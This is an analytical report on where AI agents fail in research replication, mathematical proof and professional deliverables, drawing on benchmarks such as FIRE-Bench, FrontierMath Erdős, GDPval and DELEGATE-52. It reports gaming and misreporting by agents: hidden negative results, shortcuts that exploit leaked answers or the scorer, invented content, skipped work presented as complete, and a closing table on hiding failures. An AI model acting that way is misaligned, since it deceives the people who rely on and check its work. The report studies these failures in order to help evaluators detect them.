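| Personas | The five traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the test as easy as possible |
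| Personas | The measure of success may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals do not prove that no signal works | Six failed statistics do not rule out an advantage |
| TabPFN | Earlier work already contains the main contribution | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

The AI reviewer differed from the experts mainly in emphasis. It listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. It was also more lenient, mostly giving a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts clearly rejected. One external AI tool even recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

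The AI reviews may still be useful for finding faults, but two papers are not enough to show this. Both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A proper test would also include good papers.

This experiment, which did not use an AI grader, supports the finding that agents often identify a flaw without acting on it. But the two studies differ on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant case of an agent hiding or misrepresenting its experiments, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Fei and colleagues found exaggerated findings or hidden negative results in 86% of runs with the same model, Opus 4.8. The results probably differ partly because the studies defined misrepresentation differently. The TabPFN agent reported its failed experiments openly but drew too broad a conclusion from them, which Fei and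 colleagues could have counted as exaggeration.

### How much two rejected papers can show

The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa remarked in passing that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which suggests that his own approach may have influenced his judgment. Both graders also co-authored the study. Some of the researchers who led it had argued publicly that runaway AI progress is unlikely soon, which they disclose as a possible bias.

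Blind review has its own problems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The low scores are probably not due only to bias, because some faults in the agents' papers, such as excess pages and small experiments, do not depend on who graded them.

The original authors had worked on their papers for months, and nobody gave another group of researchers the same six days and budget as the agents, so it is unknown whether people would have done better. The scores show only that the agents fell short of a top conference's standard.

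Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to test whether the model or the framework, OpenClaw, had caused the poor results. The new agent used a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial changes. Like the first agent, it ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused, whereas the first agent had spent too little. The repeat makes OpenClaw a less likely cause, but it adds only one run on one of the two questions.

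The researchers could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. They planned follow-up runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. With so few papers, even one accepted result from a newer model would change the overall findings considerably.

### Rediscovering known results

Grading research depends less on the grader's taste when the answer is already known. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used 30 published papers about the behaviour of language models. It gave agents only each paper's research question, data and evaluation criteria, and the agents had to design and run their own experiments. An AI model then split the agents' conclusions into individual claims and compared them with the paper's findings.

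The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the precision of the agent's claims with their recall of the paper's findings. Each agent attempted each task three times. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average, 46.7, and the OpenHands framework with o4-mini had the lowest, 31.9.

Wang, Bai and colleagues traced each wrong or missing claim to the stage where the problem first arose. An AI model proposed the stage, and the researchers checked its proposal against the run record. In all four agents, most errors arose in planning and drawing conclusions rather than in writing code and running experiments.

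Agents made a planning error in a task on racial bias in medicine. The original researchers removed every sign of a patient's race from clinical notes, then added a single racial label and compared a model's predictions for different labels. Since everything else in the notes stayed the same, any difference had to come from the label. The agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race, so they could not tell which clue the model was responding to. Two of the four agents scored 0 on this task, and none scored above 34.2.

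An agent might also lose points for a valid finding that was not in the paper. Wang, Bai and colleagues checked the claims that did not match the paper and found that only 4.5% to 10.9% were plausible alternatives. At least three quarters contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question.

These results support the view that planning and analysis cause more trouble than implementation, but the choice of tasks favours that view because the 30 core tasks needed little computing power and no large-scale training. On ten further tasks about image models and the inner workings of neural networks, all three agents scored below 25 on average. On tasks that needed more computation, the most common errors were in implementation and execution rather than planning. For instance, OpenHands with GPT-5 exceeded its one-hour limit on three of five tasks about neural networks.

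The experiments also date mainly from August 2025. Newer agents may have fewer problems with long computations, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. Evaluators should still not assume that agents can handle the engineering when a project needs large training runs or a difficult set-up.

### Research tasks with a score

On some research tasks, agents already match or beat experts. Kirgis and colleagues cite a Prime Intellect experiment in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which agents did better than people at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. Both companies reported their own results. In academic work, Nadgir and colleagues found that agents could reproduce most of the published results in CORE-Bench.

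All of these tasks have results that can be checked. In the training tasks, the agent can also try an idea, measure the result and keep the change if it helps, so a bad idea wastes only one attempt. The TabPFN agent had no such measurement for judging whether six failed approaches were enough to conclude that none would work.

The contrast suggests that agents can do much of the engineering in machine-learning research and can search effectively when someone else has defined success. They have more trouble deciding which experiment would answer a question and whether the evidence is good enough. The contrast does not show that the missing score caused the failures, because the open-ended projects also required original ideas and had to meet the standard of a top conference, while the training tasks only required a better score than a human baseline. Developers may also be more likely to publish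 their successes.

Wang, Bai and colleagues provide a somewhat fairer comparison, because they gave the same agents both kinds of work and scored it in the same way. The agents did best when the question largely determined the experiment. On a task about how well models find information at different positions in a long text, the best score was 91.7. They did worse when they had to design a controlled comparison, as in the medical task. But the second kind of task may be harder for people too, and the researchers did not test people on either.

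When a task is scored, an agent can also err by getting a good score without doing what the task asked. In one AutoResearchEval task, an agent had to learn from training data how to solve several equations. For one of them, it found the exact solution in the task's instructions and submitted that formula without reading the data. The formula's measured error was close to zero.

The AI grader found that the agent had fitted its work to the scoring system or used leaked test data in 81 of the 800 runs. If all 81 were among the 240 runs on tasks with a score, about a third of those 240 runs would be affected. As with the shortcuts in CORE-Bench, neither problem is visible from the score alone.

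## Where errors fall in mathematical research

Mathematicians can check a proof more completely than scientists can check an experiment. If every step follows from earlier ones, the conclusion is true, and no later measurement can overturn it. A computer can check the proof if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The code states the theorem and each step of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked.

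A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof only against the theorem as written in the code. If that theorem differs from the question the mathematician meant to ask, a valid proof may be useless. AI systems working on open problems have made many invalid steps and have also produced many valid proofs that didn't answer the intended question.

### Aletheia's answers to 700 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind spent a week running Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that the site still listed as open. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, not in Lean, and an AI checker inside the system decides which ones might be correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*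 (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers survived each check:

| Stage | Answers left | Share of previous row | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | | 100% |
| Passed by Aletheia's own checker | 212 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Clear enough for people to grade | 200 | 94.3% | 28.6% |
| Valid proof | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Valid and answers the intended question | 13 | 20.6% | 1.9% |
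| Apparently new | 5 | 38.5% | 0.7% |

Aletheia's checker held back 488 of 700 answers. Some of those may have been correct, but the team did not have enough experts to grade all 700. Of the answers the checker passed, people could grade 200, and 137 of these (68.5%) had fundamental flaws.

Human readers caught these flaws. Most of the first readers did not specialise in the problem's field, and they quickly cut the pool to 27 answers for the specialists. Since 63 answers were valid, these readers must have removed at least 36 valid ones. Apparently, non-specialists could often see that a valid proof had missed the point of the problem.

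Most of the failures among Aletheia's graded answers (137 of 187) were invalid proofs. The other 50 were valid proofs that answered the wrong question. Only a valid proof could fail in this second way, and 79% of the 63 valid proofs did. Someone who had confirmed that a proof was valid would therefore still have had good reason to expect that it missed the question.

### Valid proofs of an unintended question

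Most of these misreadings came from definitions. Aletheia did not have the conventions from Bloom's website and often used a different but legitimate meaning of a technical term. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Feng and colleagues could probably have prevented many of the 50 by putting the definitions in the prompt.

Problem 75, which concerns graphs (networks of points joined by lines), shows how hard such a mistake can be to find. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no line joins two of the same colour. Erdős asked whether a graph can have chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, even though every large finite piece of it contains a large set of points with no lines between them. Aletheia answered yes, with a valid argument that followed directly from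 a theorem published in 2020.

Outside experts then told the team that this was not the intended problem. The website had accurately copied the question from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it. He had stated it correctly in two other papers.

Another of Google's internal models tried a stronger version of the same problem. Correctly stated, that version requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, but the website omitted this condition, and the published form of the model's proof uses a graph with more. The model also made an invalid step, which people repaired by adding an assumption, and cited a result that does not exist. A 1982 paper co-written by Erdős already contained essentially the same argument. Lean would have caught only the invalid step.

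### Answers that were already in the literature

Of the 13 answers to the intended question, eight were already in the literature. Aletheia found five of these there and worked out the other three itself before people found them in published work. The remaining five appeared to be new, but three of them solved only part of a problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an overview from November, gives the number of open problems solved as four.

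The team had at one point counted nine new results, but the number fell because they kept finding earlier solutions. Searching for these took longer than checking the proofs. One problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. A 1981 paper had settled another in a passing remark, apparently written without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five new results would merit a research paper by itself.

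OpenAI made the same mistake publicly in October 2025. One of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful, but it hadn't proved the results itself.

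Newer models soon overtook the December 2025 version of Aletheia. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aletheia's error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often current systems fail. The kinds of errors it made are still relevant, because a better prover can also misread a badly worded question.

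### First Proof

*First Proof* (2026) removes some of these difficulties through its choice of problems. It presented ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research. The contributors had proved the answers but not published them, so a system could not look them up. The organisers posted the answers in encrypted form and gave the public a week to try the questions. Each question was well specified, so the exercise mainly tests whether a system can find a valid proof.

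Results from the first batch are hard to compare because the organisers did not enforce rules or grade it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, expert reviewers judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct, and most assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. Scientific American reported that experts began to question some credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the answers were out.

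For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) lists four: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three systems that academic teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton had built around publicly available models. Thirty referees reviewed 39 proofs, two or three per proof, without knowing their source. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade. That figure combines the best results of four systems, so a user of any one of them should expect a lower one.

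The gaps that referees found were unevenly spread across the systems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which uses the referees' reports to test AI proof checkers, leaves out one of the four systems on the organisers' advice because each of its proofs contained many errors. The checkers first confirm that a proof addresses the assigned problem, so their developers evidently did not assume that it would, even when the question was well specified.

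### FrontierMath Erdős

Referees have to repeat their work for every new system, while Lean can check any number of proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) introduced a test that relies entirely on Lean. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems still open. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

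A program called Comparator then checks the submission on a separate, clean system. It accepts a proof only if the theorem is identical to the official statement, the definitions are unchanged and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. An AI system therefore can't pass by proving a similar theorem or assuming the result.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. All the other attempts ran out of budget without a verified proof. Readers could not mistake these failures for solutions, so they do far less harm than Aletheia's 137 flawed answers.

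The researchers also gave Astra further attempts, often with more money. It solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time and failed every time on 56 others, which it attempted two to five times each. Only problems 1, 548 and 571 had mixed results. Some of the 56 may also be near Astra's limit, because it could easily fail two to five times in a row on a problem it occasionally solves.

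Some failed attempts may also contain correct arguments. Lean's library lacks many results that mathematicians cite freely, so a system may have to prove them from scratch. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, whose disproof took 18 pages originally and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. The 3% score measures how often Astra could both find a proof and formalise it within the budget.

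The score was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), whereas all ten results OpenAI released in August had them. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

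The first corrections came a day later. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes these revisions as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. Infobae's later report credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit.

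The three withdrawals should count as one error with two consequences, like the misread dates in the shop-sales example. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is a minimum because it includes only problems that people found within days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but he worries about errors, some possibly serious, in the proofs without Lean verification.

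Few people can check those proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Some of the proofs are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

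OpenAI's release gives no failure rate comparable to Aletheia's. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the unpublished attempts may include minor successes as well as failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. These would show which areas of mathematics are still beyond the model.

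### What a formal check leaves to people

A full Lean proof would have exposed the sign error before publication. Barring rare software bugs, Lean rejects invalid steps. But it does not check that the theorem in the code is the one people wanted to prove.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent searched for Lean proofs of 353 statements taken from Erdős problems. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of those problems. The answer to another, problem 741, depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for a second, and a third is still open. Lean correctly accepted both results, although they give opposite answers to what looks like the same question.

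People can look for such mistakes before any system attempts the problem. The FrontierMath Erdős set takes 50 of its statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library of conjectures written in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) recommends accompanying a problem with easy versions whose answers are already known. If someone can disprove an easy version that should be true, a definition is probably wrong. An AI system translated the other 18 statements, and Bloom compared each with the original problem. Epoch AI still warned that errors might remain and sought further expert review.

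Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or worth having. It would accept a proof copied from a 1982 paper. For a formally verified result, an expert's time is therefore best spent checking the statement and searching the literature. The statement may be only a few lines long even when the proof has thousands, but judging it requires knowing what the person who posed the problem meant.

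## Where errors fall in professional work

A client who orders an animation or a market report usually gives a short brief and judges the result partly by standards the brief doesn't mention, whereas the requirements of a mathematical proof can be stated exactly. Researchers have tested AI systems on such client work with three methods that reveal different errors: asking experts whether they would accept the result, scoring it with programs, and measuring how well a document stays intact through repeated editing.

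### Why experts rejected the work

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, turned their own past work into tasks that take about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's. The graders weren't told which was which, although they may have recognized some models by their writing style.

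Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that test, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file they never delivered, or ignored the supplied data. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. All four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

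Better instructions reduced GPT-5's formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs had contained black squares. After Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert every page into an image and inspect it before submitting, the squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. An evaluator who finds a cluster of similar errors should try such an instruction before concluding that the model can't do the work.

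Work that loses a comparison with a professional's can still be usable. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost, they called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about another 26% unfit for use. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred the model's version. The remaining work, nearly half, was good enough for a client to use, though the professional's version was better.

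The projects in the *Remote Labor Index* are larger. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. Half of them had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's version as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

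The evaluators' written reasons, from about 400 evaluations, fell into four groups:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

One deliverable could have several of these problems. A client would have noticed many of them immediately, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, or a house that looked different in two views. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking requires watching a video or playing a game.

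The reported rate of agreement between evaluators was 94.4%, but two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

These results are now out of date. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Claude Fable 5 has reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the new record to July 2026. About five in six projects still fail, but the score alone doesn't show which of the four problems have become rarer. A sixth of the older agents' files were corrupted, but that rate may not apply to Fable 5.

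### From rejected work to its cause

An expert's reason for rejecting a deliverable doesn't show what caused the problem. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for causes in *Agents' Last Exam*, a test with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Professionals helped build it, and many submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks.

Programs grade about 93% of the task types. In a machining task, for instance, a program simulates the cutting tool's path. The agent gets zero if the tool collides with anything. Otherwise, its score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the reference. Where a program can't do the grading, as with a rendered scene, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

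Sun and colleagues ran agents on 152 of the tasks. GPT-5.5 in Codex did best, earning full marks on 24% of them, followed by GPT-5.5 in the researchers' own framework (23%) and Fable 5 in Claude Code (22%). Many of the failed attempts earned partial credit. On the easiest group of tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned full marks 38% of the time, but its average score was 65 out of 100.

To find causes, the researchers sorted the failures of one system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, which had passed 13% of the tasks:

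| Cause | Share of failures | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | 47% | Wrong strategy (30%), stopping early or leaving out deliverables (17%) |
| Understanding | 31% | Gaps in domain knowledge (25%), invented data or results (6%) |
| Execution | 22% | Wrong format or location (10%), bugs (8%), trouble with graphical software (4%) |

They also defined a fourth cause, infrastructure, for problems outside the agent's control. It does not appear in the results because they excluded runs that hit the five-hour time limit and counted trouble with graphical software under execution. About 4.5% of all Claude Code runs hit the limit, so including them would not have changed the ranking.

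Sun and colleagues add the first two rows together and conclude that the main obstacle is domain knowledge, but their own definitions don't support this. A failure belongs under "approach" if the agent understood the field but chose the wrong plan, so gaps in knowledge account for only 25% of the failures. The boundary between the two categories is also unclear. Under the sorting instructions, an error counts as domain knowledge if an expert in the field would have avoided it, and an expert would avoid most errors, including a badly chosen method.

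The way the failures were sorted is another weakness. Codex read each run's logs, but not the full transcript, and wrote a summary with evidence. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then assigned a cause from the summary alone. Sun and colleagues do not describe comparing its labels with human judgments, as Fei and colleagues did for their grader, though an older model may be able to sort short summaries well. With at most about 130 failures, chance alone could also move the 47% by about nine percentage points in either direction.

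Individual runs are easier to interpret. In one task, two readers had marked a partly collapsed lung differently on each of nine chest X-rays, and the agent had to inspect every image and decide which reader was right. It delivered the three required tables, with all nine cases, but it had looked closely at only a few images. For the rest, it relied on the coordinates of the marks and on rules of thumb. It scored 0.33 out of 1. The tables were in the correct format, and nothing in them showed that the agent had skipped most of the work.

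The scores also differed between occupations. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environmental work, with average scores between about 55% and 85%. They scored about 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suggest that models get more training on work that resembles programming. That is plausible, but the 152 tasks cover 13 broad domains, so each domain has only about a dozen. A few unusually hard education tasks would lower both models' scores, so these low scores don't show that education in general is difficult for AI systems.

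### How documents deteriorate

Each task in *GDPval* and *Agents' Last Exam* is a fresh request. But much office work is editing existing documents, and an agent that makes the requested change may damage other parts of the document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research studied this problem in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

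They avoided the need for an answer key by pairing every edit with another that reverses it. For example, a model receives a charity's ledger and has to split it into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and has to merge them into one ledger in order of date. If it makes no mistakes, it ends up with the original ledger. The researchers chain ten such round trips together, which makes 20 interactions, and compare the document with the original after each round trip:

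RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k interactions, and sim is a similarity score from 0 to 1, which the paper reports as a percentage. Each domain has its own way of calculating similarity. For instance, a program breaks a recipe into ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect.

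The test included 19 models, the newest from early 2026. Five of them show the range among the better ones:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The three best models in the test lost 25% on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Short trials can mislead, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20.

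The method misses errors that the second edit reverses. For example, if a model converts a ledger into euros at the wrong rate and then converts it back at the same rate, the original amounts return. The score also doesn't identify which of the two edits caused the damage. Few people ask an assistant to undo every change it makes, so the 25% measures how well models preserve content under demanding edits and is a poor forecast of what a typical office would lose.

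Models did best on Python code. After 20 interactions, 17 of the 19 models still scored at least 98, the researchers' threshold for trusting a model with the work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold in 11 of the 52 domains. Models also did relatively well on documents with a rigid, repetitive structure, such as chess games and descriptions of molecules. They did worse on prose and on documents with a varied vocabulary, including fiction, recipes and textile patterns. Edits that rearranged the whole document, such as splitting, merging and sorting into categories, caused more damage than local changes.

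### Rare severe errors and many small ones

Most of the damage to documents came from large drops in single round trips, although the averages suggest a small loss with each edit. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures caused between 81% and 97% of the total damage, depending on the model. Most other round trips returned the document almost intact.

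For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38% of runs had at least one critical failure within 20 interactions. The model lost 19 points on average, and critical failures caused 86% of that loss. Runs with critical failures must therefore have lost roughly 40 points to them on average, while all the smaller errors together accounted for less than 3 points of the model's average loss. The better models in the test made about as many small errors as the others. They did better because their critical failures came later and less often.

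The difference matters to anyone who checks such work by sampling. Suppose two assistants each damage an average of 20% of a document. One damages every document by 20%, so a manager who reads a single document carefully will find the problem. The other leaves 60 of every 100 documents intact and ruins half the content of the remaining 40. A manager who checks three of these documents at random has about a 22% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may then stop checking.

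Quick checks on every document would help catch severe errors, but the right check depends on the model. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which counting a ledger's rows would reveal. With the strongest models, most of the damage came from altered content. A ledger with the right number of rows but several wrong amounts would pass the row count, so someone would also have to compare its totals with the original's.

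Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, GPT-5.4 by about 3 points. The researchers used a basic framework and acknowledge that a better one might help. Longer documents also lowered scores. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 with documents of 10,000. Removing unrelated files from the model's context, which users can do without new software, raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

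### Invented content in research reports

Unlike an agent editing a document, an agent that searches the web and writes a long report has to produce all the text itself, and it may include claims that no source supports. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classified the failures of such agents. Invented content, which the study calls "strategic content fabrication", accounted for 18.95% of failures, and reports that departed from the requested content accounted for another 10.73%. Weak analysis, repetition and poor structure brought the total for the writing stage to about 39%, so most failures arose before the agent started writing.

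The 18.95% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how much of a typical report is invented or how many reports contain inventions. The word "strategic" suggests an intention to deceive, which a count of unsupported passages can't establish.

Newer systems still have this problem, though its size is uncertain. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026) describes agents that run out of evidence and then write passages with little basis in their sources. It also reports that when sources disagree, an agent may rely on the one it found first, or on the most prominent one, without checking it against the others. A false claim produced this way has a genuine citation, so a reader who only confirms that the source exists will miss the error.

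*LifeSearch* (2026), also from October, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on research for everyday life and work. Each task has around 20 requirements. Agents often wrote a fluent summary of the topic but left out some of the names, figures or dates the user had asked for. Some agents also used current data when the question specified an earlier cutoff, so their figures were wrong for the period in question.

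### Which clusters recur

Four of the studies give reasons for failure that can be compared, although they counted different things. The percentages for *Agents' Last Exam* and the deep-research study are shares of failures, while those for the *Remote Labor Index* are shares of all deliverables. A dash means the study has no comparable category.

| Type of error | *Agents' Last Exam* | *GDPval* | *Remote Labor Index* | Deep-research study |
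|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped requirements | 17%, plus part of "wrong strategy" | Main reason for three of four models | 35.7% | 10.7% |
| Faulty files or formatting | 10% | Main reason for GPT-5 | 17.6% | – |
| Invented content | 6% | Occasional in all four models | – | 19.0% |
| Missing domain knowledge | 25% | – | – | – |

Skipped requirements are the most consistent finding. They appear in all four columns, with both human and automated grading, and again in *LifeSearch* with models from 2026. They are also among the easiest errors to look for, because a reviewer can check the work against each line of the brief without subject expertise.

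It is much less certain that missing domain knowledge forms a separate cluster. Only *Agents' Last Exam* quantifies it, for a single system and with unvalidated labels. Human graders may well have seen the same errors and recorded them as poor quality. Rawat and Flek's astrophysics study provides stronger evidence, because the failures were concentrated in steps that the documentation did not explain.

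Invention varies with the kind of work and the model. A long report gives an agent many chances to add an unsupported sentence. When a program compares a spreadsheet with a reference, it marks an invented number as wrong but doesn't identify it as invented. Fei and colleagues' research agents also differed widely in how often they invented material on identical tasks, so an evaluator can't assume that one system's rate applies to another, even for the same job.

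Clients discover some file problems immediately, such as a video that won't open, and these made up a good part of the rejections in 2025. Other file problems are silent, such as the altered amounts in a DELEGATE-52 ledger. As agents get better at producing files that open and look professional, the share of file problems that are silent should rise. The shift from deleted to altered content in stronger models is consistent with this.

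Other clusters of errors depend heavily on how the test was built. *Agents' Last Exam* often gives a score of zero if one required item is missing. In a music transcription task, an agent got no credit for its sound file because the printed score and a screenshot were not confirmed. A client might have paid for part of that work. In *LifeSearch*, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes asked a follow-up question instead of writing the report, which ended the run because the test had no user to reply. With a real client, the question might have been the right next step.

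All these tests probably undercount misunderstandings about what the client wants. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed *GDPval*, the *Remote Labor Index* and a third test, and noted that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. In an ordinary office, where a request may be one line in an email, such misunderstandings could easily be more common than any error in the table.

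### Patterns that newer models have weakened

AI systems are probably having less trouble with graphical software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though these are the developer's own figures. A high score on that test also doesn't show that the model will choose a graphical program when a script seems easier. In *Agents' Last Exam*, 34% of the public tasks named a graphical program as the main tool, but most agents rarely used one and wrote scripts instead.

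Calculation errors and overlooked information may also be getting rarer in finance. Model ML, a software vendor, found that GPT-6 Astra calculated more accurately than GPT-5.6 Sol and caught relevant disclosures that the older model missed, including some outside the main financial tables. Its slides also scored higher on visual quality, a common source of complaints about GPT-5's work in 2025. The vendor designed and ran the test itself, so these findings need independent confirmation.

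Other new results show only that the models work faster. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra on *GDPval* tasks in September. The model took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. An agent can save turns by working efficiently or by skipping checks, and in the X-ray case the result looked complete even though checks had been skipped.

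## Whether the system signals that it has failed

A failed run does less damage when the agent reports the failure. Suppose an accounting firm gives an agent 100 sets of accounts to reconcile, and it gets 60 right. Staff need half an hour to check a set and two hours to redo one. If the agent flags its 40 failures, staff spend 80 hours redoing them. If it reports all 100 as finished, they need another 50 hours to find the failures. If they skip the checks, 40 clients receive wrong accounts. If the accounts were easier and the agent failed on only one in 100, skipping the checks would affect one client. Unreported failures therefore do the most damage near the limit of the agent's abilities, where failures are common and nobody can guess which runs failed.

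### Four ways to hide a failure

In the table, an invented agent has to list the expiry dates of 200 supplier contracts.

| Behaviour | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming that unfinished work is done | The agent opens 120 contracts and reports that it reviewed all 200 | Look at which files it opened |
| Playing down a known problem | It finds 30 unreadable scans and mentions "minor formatting issues" | Compare its notes with its report |
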